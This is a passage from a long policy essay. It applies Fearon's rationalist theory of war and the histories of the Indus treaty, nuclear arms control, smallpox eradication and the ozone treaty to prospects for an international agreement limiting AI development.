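War destroys lives and property that the two sides could have kept. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) therefore asks what prevents them from agreeing beforehand on a settlement both would prefer to fighting.

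He imagines two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Any division that gives both more than $30 is better than war, whether it is 50–50 or 65–35. A stronger state can demand more, but there is still a deal to be had. Let *p* be the chance that the first state wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to the first and second states, as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace if the first state's share is between

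*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

If the first state has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it should accept anything above $50, and the second state should be willing to let it have up to $90.

Fearon's first explanation for why they might fight anyway is private information. If each state is sure it would win, both expect war to be worth $80, and no division of $100 can give each of them that much. They could correct their estimates by comparing armies and plans, but a state may lose a hidden strength by revealing it, and a weak state has reason to bluff.

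The second is the commitment problem. Suppose the two states agree to split the money evenly, but can reopen the deal next year, before anyone has spent it. By then one of them will be strong enough to be sure of winning a war. War will be worth $80 to it, so it will insist on at least that much and leave the other with $20 or less. The declining state does better by fighting now, which is worth $30 to it. The rising state would promise to keep to the even split, but once it is strong it will have no reason to honour the promise. In Fearon's view, a rational state starts a preventive war because its rival cannot make a binding promise, rather than because of the growth in the rival's power itself.

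The third is a prize that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this less convincing because states can pay compensation, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem too. Two princes would both do better to toss a coin for the throne than to fight a war with even odds, but the loser of the toss could still raise an army.

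Fearon's model treats each state as a single rational person, so it leaves out leaders who start wars in which other people do the suffering. Fearon acknowledges this and thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. He also suspects that when land seems indivisible, domestic politics is often the reason. Princes used to sell provinces to each other, but an elected government would find that hard to do now.

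Barbara Walter, another political scientist, applied the commitment problem to civil wars in 1997. She found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. States can keep their armies after a war, but rebels who make peace usually have to disarm and live under a government that could then arrest them. Walter found that talks succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the parties had been fighting about, and usually failed when none did. Outside powers may have preferred to guarantee settlements that already looked promising, which would make their guarantees seem more effective than they were. Guarantees may also do less to keep a peace than to start one. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan 2017) cites several studies in which peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war, but also later work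 by Walter that found little evidence that peacekeeping lengthens a peace.

### Two disputes over sovereignty

From the late 1960s, around 3,500 people died in a conflict over whether Northern Ireland should remain in the United Kingdom, as unionists wanted, or join the Republic of Ireland, as nationalists wanted. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom until a majority of its people voted to leave, and Britain would have to hold a vote if a majority for a united Ireland seemed likely. In the meantime, people could be British, Irish or both, and the two communities would govern together. Each side kept its goal, but they agreed on how to decide between the two. A nationalist who expected to win a vote one day therefore had less reason to fight for a united Ireland.

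The commitment problem was harder. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) kept its weapons because it did not trust the British or the unionists, and unionists did not want to share power with a party whose allies were armed. Outsiders helped. George Mitchell, a former American senator, chaired the talks, and John de Chastelain, a Canadian general, led the commission that oversaw disarmament. Even so, the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. The shared government has collapsed several times, once for nearly five years, but the war has not resumed.

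Northern Ireland had unusual advantages. The two governments involved were friendly democracies that both wanted the violence to end, and Britain could pay for much of the peace. Other conflicts may not have all of these advantages.

India and Pakistan have had no such help over Kashmir, which both have claimed since British rule ended in 1947. The ruler of the mostly Muslim state joined it to India after fighters from Pakistan invaded. India holds that his decision was legal and final, while Pakistan holds that Kashmiris are still owed the vote on their future that the United Nations called for. Many Kashmiris would rather be independent than join either country. India, Pakistan and China each control part of the territory.

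Both of Fearon's main causes appear here. The United Nations plan of 1948 required Pakistan's fighters to leave first. India would then withdraw most of its troops, and the vote would be held. Neither country trusted the other to follow through, and the vote never took place. India also accuses Pakistan of arming militants who attack Indian targets. Pakistan denies this, so India would find it hard to tell whether Pakistan was keeping a promise to stop.

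Yet neither India nor Pakistan has usually wanted an all-out war. Neither accepts the line that divides Kashmir as final, but both have mostly preferred it to fighting for the whole territory. A conflict can therefore last for generations because each side can tolerate it. The people who live near the line suffer much of the harm, and the arrangement can break down quickly, as it did for four days in May 2025.

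### Which causes apply to AI

The commitment problem applies most clearly to AI. A country that expected its rival to become much stronger through AI would be in the position of the declining state with $30 today and $20 next year. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* draws on Fearon's paper to argue that commitment problems contribute more than private information to the risk of a pre-emptive war in the lead-up to advanced AI.

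Private information also matters. Governments and companies might exaggerate their progress to attract investors or hide it to avoid alarming a rival, and inspections that could correct mistaken beliefs risk exposing secrets. Indivisibility seems to be a weaker obstacle, as Fearon would expect, because although two governments could not each have sole control of a superintelligence, they could share its benefits or agree that neither would build it.

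Walter's remedy is not available to the United States and China, because no outside power could force either to keep a promise. The terms of their agreement would have to make cheating visible and unprofitable without an outside enforcer. But neither country would have to disarm as rebels do. A government that paused its largest training runs would keep its chips, engineers and army, and could resume them if its rival cheated. Its loss would depend mainly on how long the cheating went unnoticed.

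### Smallpox and collisions at sea

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed arms treaties without first settling their conflict. But because each side could destroy the other within an hour, nuclear weapons are a special case, and less frightening problems are a better test of whether enemies can cooperate.

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Organization that the world eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had recently returned to the organisation after boycotting it for several years. Progress was slow until 1967, when the organisation put an American doctor, Donald Henderson, in charge of a larger programme. Smallpox was then still infecting at least 10 million people a year. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States contributed money and experts.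 The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, a few months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

Neither superpower gained anything from smallpox in the other's population. Each had to keep vaccinating its own people while the disease survived anywhere, so both saved money when it disappeared. The work exposed no military secrets, and anyone could judge its progress by the number of cases. The partnership ended because smallpox had been eradicated.

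But that partnership was limited, even on smallpox. According to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, the Soviet Union was preparing smallpox as a weapon and produced it in large quantities after eradication. The weapon would have become more useful as other countries stopped vaccinating. Soviet leaders helped eradicate a disease that gave them no advantage, but secretly kept a weapon that might. A limit on training AI would require countries to give up that kind of potential advantage.

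The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required limited restraint. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other at close range, and aircraft flew low over them. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. A collision could kill sailors on both sides, and a captain who thought he was under attack might fire. The two navies agreed to stay clear of each other's formations, to signal before manoeuvring near one another, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at each other's ships. They did not agree to reduce their fleets or to keep them out of any sea.

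The agreement worked quite well because each navy could retaliate in kind. The crew affected by a breach also saw it at once, so nobody needed inspectors. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, away from politicians and the press. In October 1973, when the two countries backed opposite sides in a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, large American and Soviet fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean without a serious clash.

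The agreement was less effective where the two sides disputed territory. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The American ships had gone there partly to assert a right of passage that the Soviet Union denied. Neither side abandoned the agreement, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed, though Russian aircraft have since flown dangerously close to American ships.

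An incident hotline for AI would be similarly modest. It could stop either government from mistaking an escaped system for an attack, but both could still build more powerful systems, just as both navies could still build more ships under the 1972 agreement.

### Sixty-five years of the Indus treaty

When British India was divided in 1947, the new border cut through a single irrigation system. Business Today's *Indus Waters Treaty explained* recounts that India withheld water from canals flowing into Pakistan in April 1948, and that the two countries eventually signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, with the World Bank as mediator. The treaty gave Pakistan most of the water in the three western rivers, about 80 per cent of the whole system's flow, and gave India the three eastern rivers.

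Because the treaty gave each country its own rivers, the two would not have to agree every year on how much water each could take. India could still irrigate some land from the western rivers and build hydropower plants on them. But the treaty limited how much water its dams could hold and how their gates were designed, so that India could not cut off the flow or release a flood at will. The two governments also exchanged data on the rivers. India paid part of the cost of new canals in Pakistan, and foreign donors paid most of the rest. Uttam Kumar Sinha, an Indian expert on the treaty, said in Business Standard's *Troubled waters* that India cared less about the total volume of water than about controlling the eastern rivers, which it needed for farms and dams in Punjab and Rajasthan.

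The treaty survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. It also survived attacks that India blamed on militants based in Pakistan, including those on its parliament in 2001 and on Mumbai in 2008. After each of these, Sinha said, India debated its response but left the treaty alone.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The day after the attack, India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism". Pakistan has warned that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its share of the water as an act of war.

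India had already asked to renegotiate the treaty in January 2023, citing terrorism, climate change and a growing population. It also complained that Pakistan used the treaty's dispute procedures to obstruct Indian dams, while Pakistan argued that the dams broke the rules. In 2022 the World Bank had started parallel proceedings over the same projects, one before a neutral expert and one before a court of arbitration, and India refused to recognise the court.

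On 31 August 2026 that court ruled that the treaty remains in force despite India's suspension, and ordered interim measures, according to Outlook India's *India-Pakistan Water Row*. India rejected the ruling. In July, according to IANS's *Indus Treaty to remain in abeyance until cross-border terror ends* (2026), it had repeated at the United Nations that the suspension would last until cross-border terrorism ended. Pakistan took the court's decision to the Security Council, and India dismissed that move too. Khan (2026), in *The river in between*, found India's terms unchanged in October.

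So far the suspension has changed the rivers less than either government's language suggests. Himanshu Thakkar, who coordinates a research network on South Asian dams, told the Hindustan Times in *17 months after abeyance* that India had used no additional water. He put India's storage on the western rivers at around 1 million acre-feet, while the treaty allows 3.6 million, and more would take years to build. But India has flushed silt from dams without the notice the treaty required, and has revived a barrage it shelved in 1987 after Pakistan objected. Pakistan mainly fears what India could build later.

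This case supports both optimists and sceptics. India and Pakistan kept a valuable treaty through three wars without settling Kashmir, which shows that enemies can cooperate before they make peace. But the conflict eventually affected the treaty too, because India decided to use water to put pressure on Pakistan over another issue, which Sinha calls "coercive diplomacy, a war by other means".

India could do that because it is upstream. When one navy broke the rules at sea, the other could respond in kind, but Pakistan has no river to withhold from India. Nine in ten Pakistanis live in the Indus basin, so the suspension threatens Pakistan far more than it threatens India. For decades, India's lack of large dams, its interest in the eastern rivers and its reputation made up for this imbalance.

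An AI agreement could be vulnerable in the same way if one party stood to lose much less than the other from its collapse. That party would be tempted to threaten to leave during disputes over trade or Taiwan. Negotiators could reduce the temptation by ensuring that each side receives something the other could withhold. They would also need an accepted way to revise the terms. Dams and population growth took decades to strain the Indus treaty, but advances in AI could make a limit on compute obsolete within a few years.

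## What nuclear arms control achieved and where it failed

Eradicating smallpox and keeping warships apart required the superpowers to give up very little. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison with AI because they endangered everyone and made their owners more powerful. Scientists proposed ways to control them before anyone had tested one, and governments have since had eight decades to try.

### Two plans in one month

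In the summer of 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and open talks on controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how a version of this idea became American policy within two years. The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a State Department committee advised by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought inspections would not be enough, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a weapon. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so no country would hold them all if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the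 scheme relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to conservatives in Congress, to represent the United States, and gave him the power to make policy. Baruch made the American plan harsher before presenting it to the United Nations on 14 June, when he began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan.

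| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other resources, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In later stages, once controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who checks | An international authority that manages dangerous plants and licenses or inspects the rest | A committee under the Security Council |
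| Punishment | Swift, with no veto, and possibly by atomic attack | Whatever each country's own laws provide, with the veto intact |

Both plans ran into Fearon's commitment problem because each asked the other country to go first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the Americans while Soviet scientists kept everything they had learned.

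Baruch argued hardest about the Security Council veto. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was pointless, since other countries could go to war with a treaty violator regardless of the Council's rules. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 LessWrong post, the talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

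Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure overdetermined. American commanders wanted the bomb to make up for the larger Soviet army in Europe, and Stalin was already committed to building one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Stalin would also have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure American leaders as a threat to his survival.

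American officials also did not fear a race enough, because they expected to win it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, described the industrial contest as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He had approved an official account of how the Americans built the bomb, thinking it would be of little use to Moscow, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. This history is a reason for caution about relying on a lead in AI instead of an agreement.

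Zaidi and Dafoe are encouraged that the United States officially proposed giving up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history, an idea that would normally have sounded naive. They think this was possible because the bomb was so spectacular and the war had discredited ordinary politics. But much of the support was shallow. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took up international control only after he found that having the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if it required no substantial compromise. The scientists who cared most spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States.

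### After Cuba

The superpowers made their first agreements dealing mainly with nuclear weapons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. During the crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in English. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow. The hotline did not limit weapons or reveal either side's secrets. Leaders on both sides used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

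In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They had been discussing a complete ban since 1958, but could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Scientists monitoring from far away could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The treaty avoided the dispute by allowing underground tests to continue. Other countries could detect the banned tests from outside, so the treaty did not require inspections.

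Fear of fallout, as well as the Cuban missile crisis, probably helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, since parents had worried for years about radioactive strontium in milk. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The superpowers moved their testing underground, where about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

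### Nine countries instead of 25

In 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Nine countries do today. The usual explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been joined by nearly every country. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the members that already had the bomb in 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

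The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped most with countries that could have built a bomb but preferred not to if their neighbours held back. This situation is a stag hunt, and inspections gave the countries in it a reason to trust each other. The treaty did much less to stop governments that were determined to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

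Alliances and coercion also explain some of the restraint. West Germany and Japan had the money and engineers to build bombs, but American protection gave them less reason to do so. That protection also gave Washington leverage over its allies. When South Korea pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, American officials threatened to reconsider the whole relationship, and South Korea backed down. Some governments have used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in 2025. Nuclear weapons are also expensive and difficult to make. Sweden considered building them for years before deciding against it, and Libya bought equipment that it never managed to use properly.

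The NPT's share of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons remains uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975 under the same American pressure that later ended its weapons programme. But the treaty and the pressure also reinforced each other, because a country is easier to isolate when it breaks a rule nearly everyone has accepted than when it merely does something its rivals dislike.

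Both superpowers wanted this rule, which helps explain why they could agree on it but not on Baruch's plan. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, discusses the contrast in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The superpowers gave up little under the treaty. Their promise to work towards disarmament has caused resentment ever since, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document.

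### Living beside the factory

Stalin would not tolerate foreign inspectors. Forty years later Mikhail Gorbachev let up to 30 Americans live beside a missile factory.

Gorbachev and President Reagan declared in November 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The following year, at Reykjavik, they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's missile defence plan, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States because it had started with more.

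The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains, had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled a longer-range missile, the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Because one stage of the SS-25 looked very much like a stage of the SS-20, American inspectors watched the factory's gate day and night. They could measure and look inside vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and later they used an X-ray machine to check what was in the canisters. In March 1990, during a dispute over the machine, the Soviets shipped some missiles without letting the Americans scan them, and the two governments then had to agree on procedures. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch outside a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

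Inspectors watched the factory gates for 13 years, until 2001, continuing after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They could tell what left a factory but learned little about how it was made, so each country could reassure the other without giving up many secrets.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986, despite the hotline, the test ban, the NPT and two rounds of talks on limiting long-range missiles. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, puts the 1986 peak at about 70,000. The total is now about 12,000, more than 80 per cent lower. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* gives more than 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, and over 600 for China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, probably because it leaves out retired warheads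 waiting for dismantlement.

Most of the reduction in nuclear arsenals came as the Cold War was ending or afterwards, when the two sides were less hostile. While they were still enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union managed to install a hotline, ban the most visible tests and keep other countries from arming. If AI follows the same pattern, hostile countries could set up a hotline, but they would agree to large cuts in computing power only after relations improved.

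### Sharing the locks

Rivals can also make each other's weapons safer without reducing their number. In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Better locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer too, because they reduced the risk that a Soviet officer would start a war on his own.

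In the 1990s the United States helped Russia guard its warheads and nuclear material, but declined to help China with similar locks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compared cases in which the United States shared such technology with cases in which it held back. As Hatz summarises his study, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. One country can explain a simple idea to another in a speech or a conversation, but sharing a more complex device requires engineers from both countries to work together, which may reveal how their weapons are built. The United States and Russia had a longer record of contact between weapons scientists, while exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories broke down in the late 1990s amid American accusations of espionage.

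With so few cases, the effect of trust between scientists cannot be separated from the effect of relations between governments, and Russia in the 1990s was poorer and friendlier than the Soviet Union had been. But Ding's explanation fits Bucknall and colleagues' worry that joint research on AI safety could expose secrets. Drawing on the same history, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may want to make its competitors safer in its own interest, but might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to share technical methods. It also argues that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later.

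That contact is fragile even on nuclear matters. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre near Beijing for training in nuclear security. The American non-profit NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, but in a dialogue that NTI and two Chinese organisations arranged.

### The limits expire

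The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. The United States had accused Russia for five years of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and neither side still had inspectors in place to settle the matter. American officials also disliked that the treaty restricted the United States but not China, which had never signed it and had built hundreds of missiles in the range the treaty banned.

That left New START, a 2010 treaty under which the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the limits. He said that Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles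 Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). As with the Indus treaty, a wider conflict eventually disrupted an agreement that had survived earlier crises.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, Fox News reported. China replied that its arsenal was far smaller and that the others should cut theirs first. Russia said that any talks covering China should also cover Britain and France.

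All of these governments say they favour some limit, but they disagree about whose weapons it should cover. This bargaining problem has become harder as the number of important players has grown. A limit on AI that began with only the United States and China could run into the same difficulty once other countries caught up.

On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces, which they had suspended in 2021. The next day the Kremlin said that both sides recognised the need to begin arms talks quickly. Six months later they still had no dialogue on the subject, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Washington had turned down an extension of the treaty in the hope of something better. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started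 "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence from 1985 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. Xi proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, Kang reports, which would extend the idea of the 1963 hotline to China.

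The end of New START's limit does not necessarily lead to a new arms race. In February the United States and Russia each still deployed about 1,700 warheads, which was compatible with the treaty's limit of 1,550 because it counted each bomber as a single warhead. But each country now has to plan for what the other might do without a cap or inspections.

Nuclear arms control is therefore evidence that rivals can limit a shared danger while their conflict continues, though it may take them a long time. The test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the INF Treaty, the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, came after 42. Humanity survived those decades, but the near misses described earlier make it hard to say how much credit the treaties deserve. If AI reaches a dangerous level within a few years, governments may have time for something like the hotline and the test ban, but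 not for decades of gradual improvement.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Many writers doubt that nuclear history can tell us much about AI. Hatz accepts most of the differences they list but argues that the comparison can still be useful, for instance in showing what is likely to fail, as long as nobody treats it as a template. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

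Most people who build AI work for private companies, whereas governments owned and paid for the early nuclear programmes. A president who promised to limit AI would therefore need the power to bind firms at home. This complicates an agreement, but governments do regulate private companies and have opened them to foreign inspectors before. Soviet inspectors watched a Utah plant owned by a private company, Hercules, for 13 years.

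AI's commercial value is more of a problem. A warhead earns nothing, so a country that gives one up loses only military power. The NPT could offer nuclear electricity in exchange for renouncing the bomb because electricity and bombs are different products, although some of the same equipment can make fuel for both. With AI, the same system may have both the capabilities that governments would like to sell and those they fear.

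Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that may matter even more. Once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, it gains little from additional nuclear weapons, so it gives up little by accepting a limit. They see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being useful. Ten hidden warheads would add less than 1 per cent to an arsenal of 1,550 and would hardly change the outcome of a war. A hidden AI project could matter far more if the first country to build a superintelligence gained a decisive advantage. An agreement on AI might therefore need better verification than nuclear treaties ever had, unless governments expected to gain less from being first.

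Nuclear materials are also easier to detect and count than AI systems. Uranium enrichment requires large plants, and nuclear tests shake the ground. Anyone who obtains a trained AI system can copy it like any other file, and critics of an "IAEA for AI" doubt that an agency could keep track of software that changes so quickly. But the chips used in training are physical objects, and Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz also reviews, thinks verifying AI agreements could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors focus on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance.

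The response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 was hardly unified. The bombing showed what the weapon could do to an enemy, which was a reason to want one. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how Stalin, who did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects, committed himself fully to building one after August 1945. Several of the works that Hatz reviews nevertheless contrast a unified response to Hiroshima with today's disagreement about AI, which they say has had no comparable event to persuade everyone of the danger.

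The Cuban crisis had a different effect because two leaders saw that they could lose control of events and die along with everyone else. An AI attack that crippled one country might persuade others to build the same capability. A system that escaped its developers and harmed the country that built it would be more like the Cuban crisis, unless other governments blamed it on a rival's incompetence.

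## Why the ozone treaty worked and other bans held or broke

Besides restricting nuclear weapons, governments have agreed to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to emit less of the gases that warm the planet, and to give up weapons made from germs and poisons. The ozone agreement worked very well, but the Soviet Union broke the ban on germ weapons on an enormous scale for nearly two decades. Much of the difference depended on how clear the danger was, how much countries gave up by complying, whether others could see cheating, and what a country lost by staying out.

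### Saving the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that escaped CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone at that height blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so people get more skin cancer and cataracts where the ozone is thinner.

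The companies that made CFCs, led by DuPont in the United States, replied that the theory was unproven and that controls would be expensive. American regulators banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing, and DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes once further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 DuPont switched to supporting international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had reason to expect new American rules anyway, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too.

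The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research on the ozone layer but required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole, but the decisive measurements came within months. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

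The danger to the ozone layer was less clear in 1987 than it seems in hindsight. Governments started with a cut they could manage and deepened it as evidence accumulated.

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency put the benefits at more than $1 trillion even if no other country cut back on ozone-depleting chemicals. By these estimates, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it was better off making cuts regardless of what other countries did.

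Poorer countries had less to gain from the ozone treaty because ozone loss was smallest near the equator. India and China also wanted refrigerators that their people could afford, so good science alone was not enough to bring them in. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepts that the starting conditions were unusually favourable but argues that the treaty's design also made a huge difference.

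The ozone treaty's main threat was a ban on trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products containing them. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out and continuing to make CFCs, but would lose 30 if the whole world stopped trading these goods with it. If members account for a fifth of that trade, the country loses 6 by staying out, so it stays out. If they account for half, it would lose 15, so it joins. The tipping point in this example is one third, and each country that joins increases what the others lose by staying out.

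The threat of a trade ban was believable because members would gain from carrying it out. Without the ban, CFC factories could have moved to countries with no limits and exported their products back to members. According to Barrett, members never had to impose it. India at first refused to join and planned to expand its CFC production. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it signed in 1992 because its possible export market was shrinking and the treaty offered to help pay for the switch from CFCs.

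Rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to cover the costs of developing countries that complied with the ozone treaty. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, a small sum compared with the benefits. Barrett also points out that the limits eventually applied to every country and were permanent, so no country could plan to return to CFCs after a few years.

Every country has now ratified the Protocol. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that, since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared. If current policies continue, it expects the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

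### Someone was making CFC-11 again

A few years after the global ban on CFC production took effect in 2010, scientists noticed that the amount of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, was falling more slowly in the air than expected. Emissions of CFC-11 rose from 2012 to 2017, possibly because of new, unreported production, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere.

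Scientists published the finding in 2018, about five years after the breach began. The delay was partly due to old refrigerators and foam, which still leak CFC-11 made legally before the ban. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* explains that nobody knows exactly how fast they leak or how long the gas survives in the air, which makes it hard to tell how much of the emissions is illegal.

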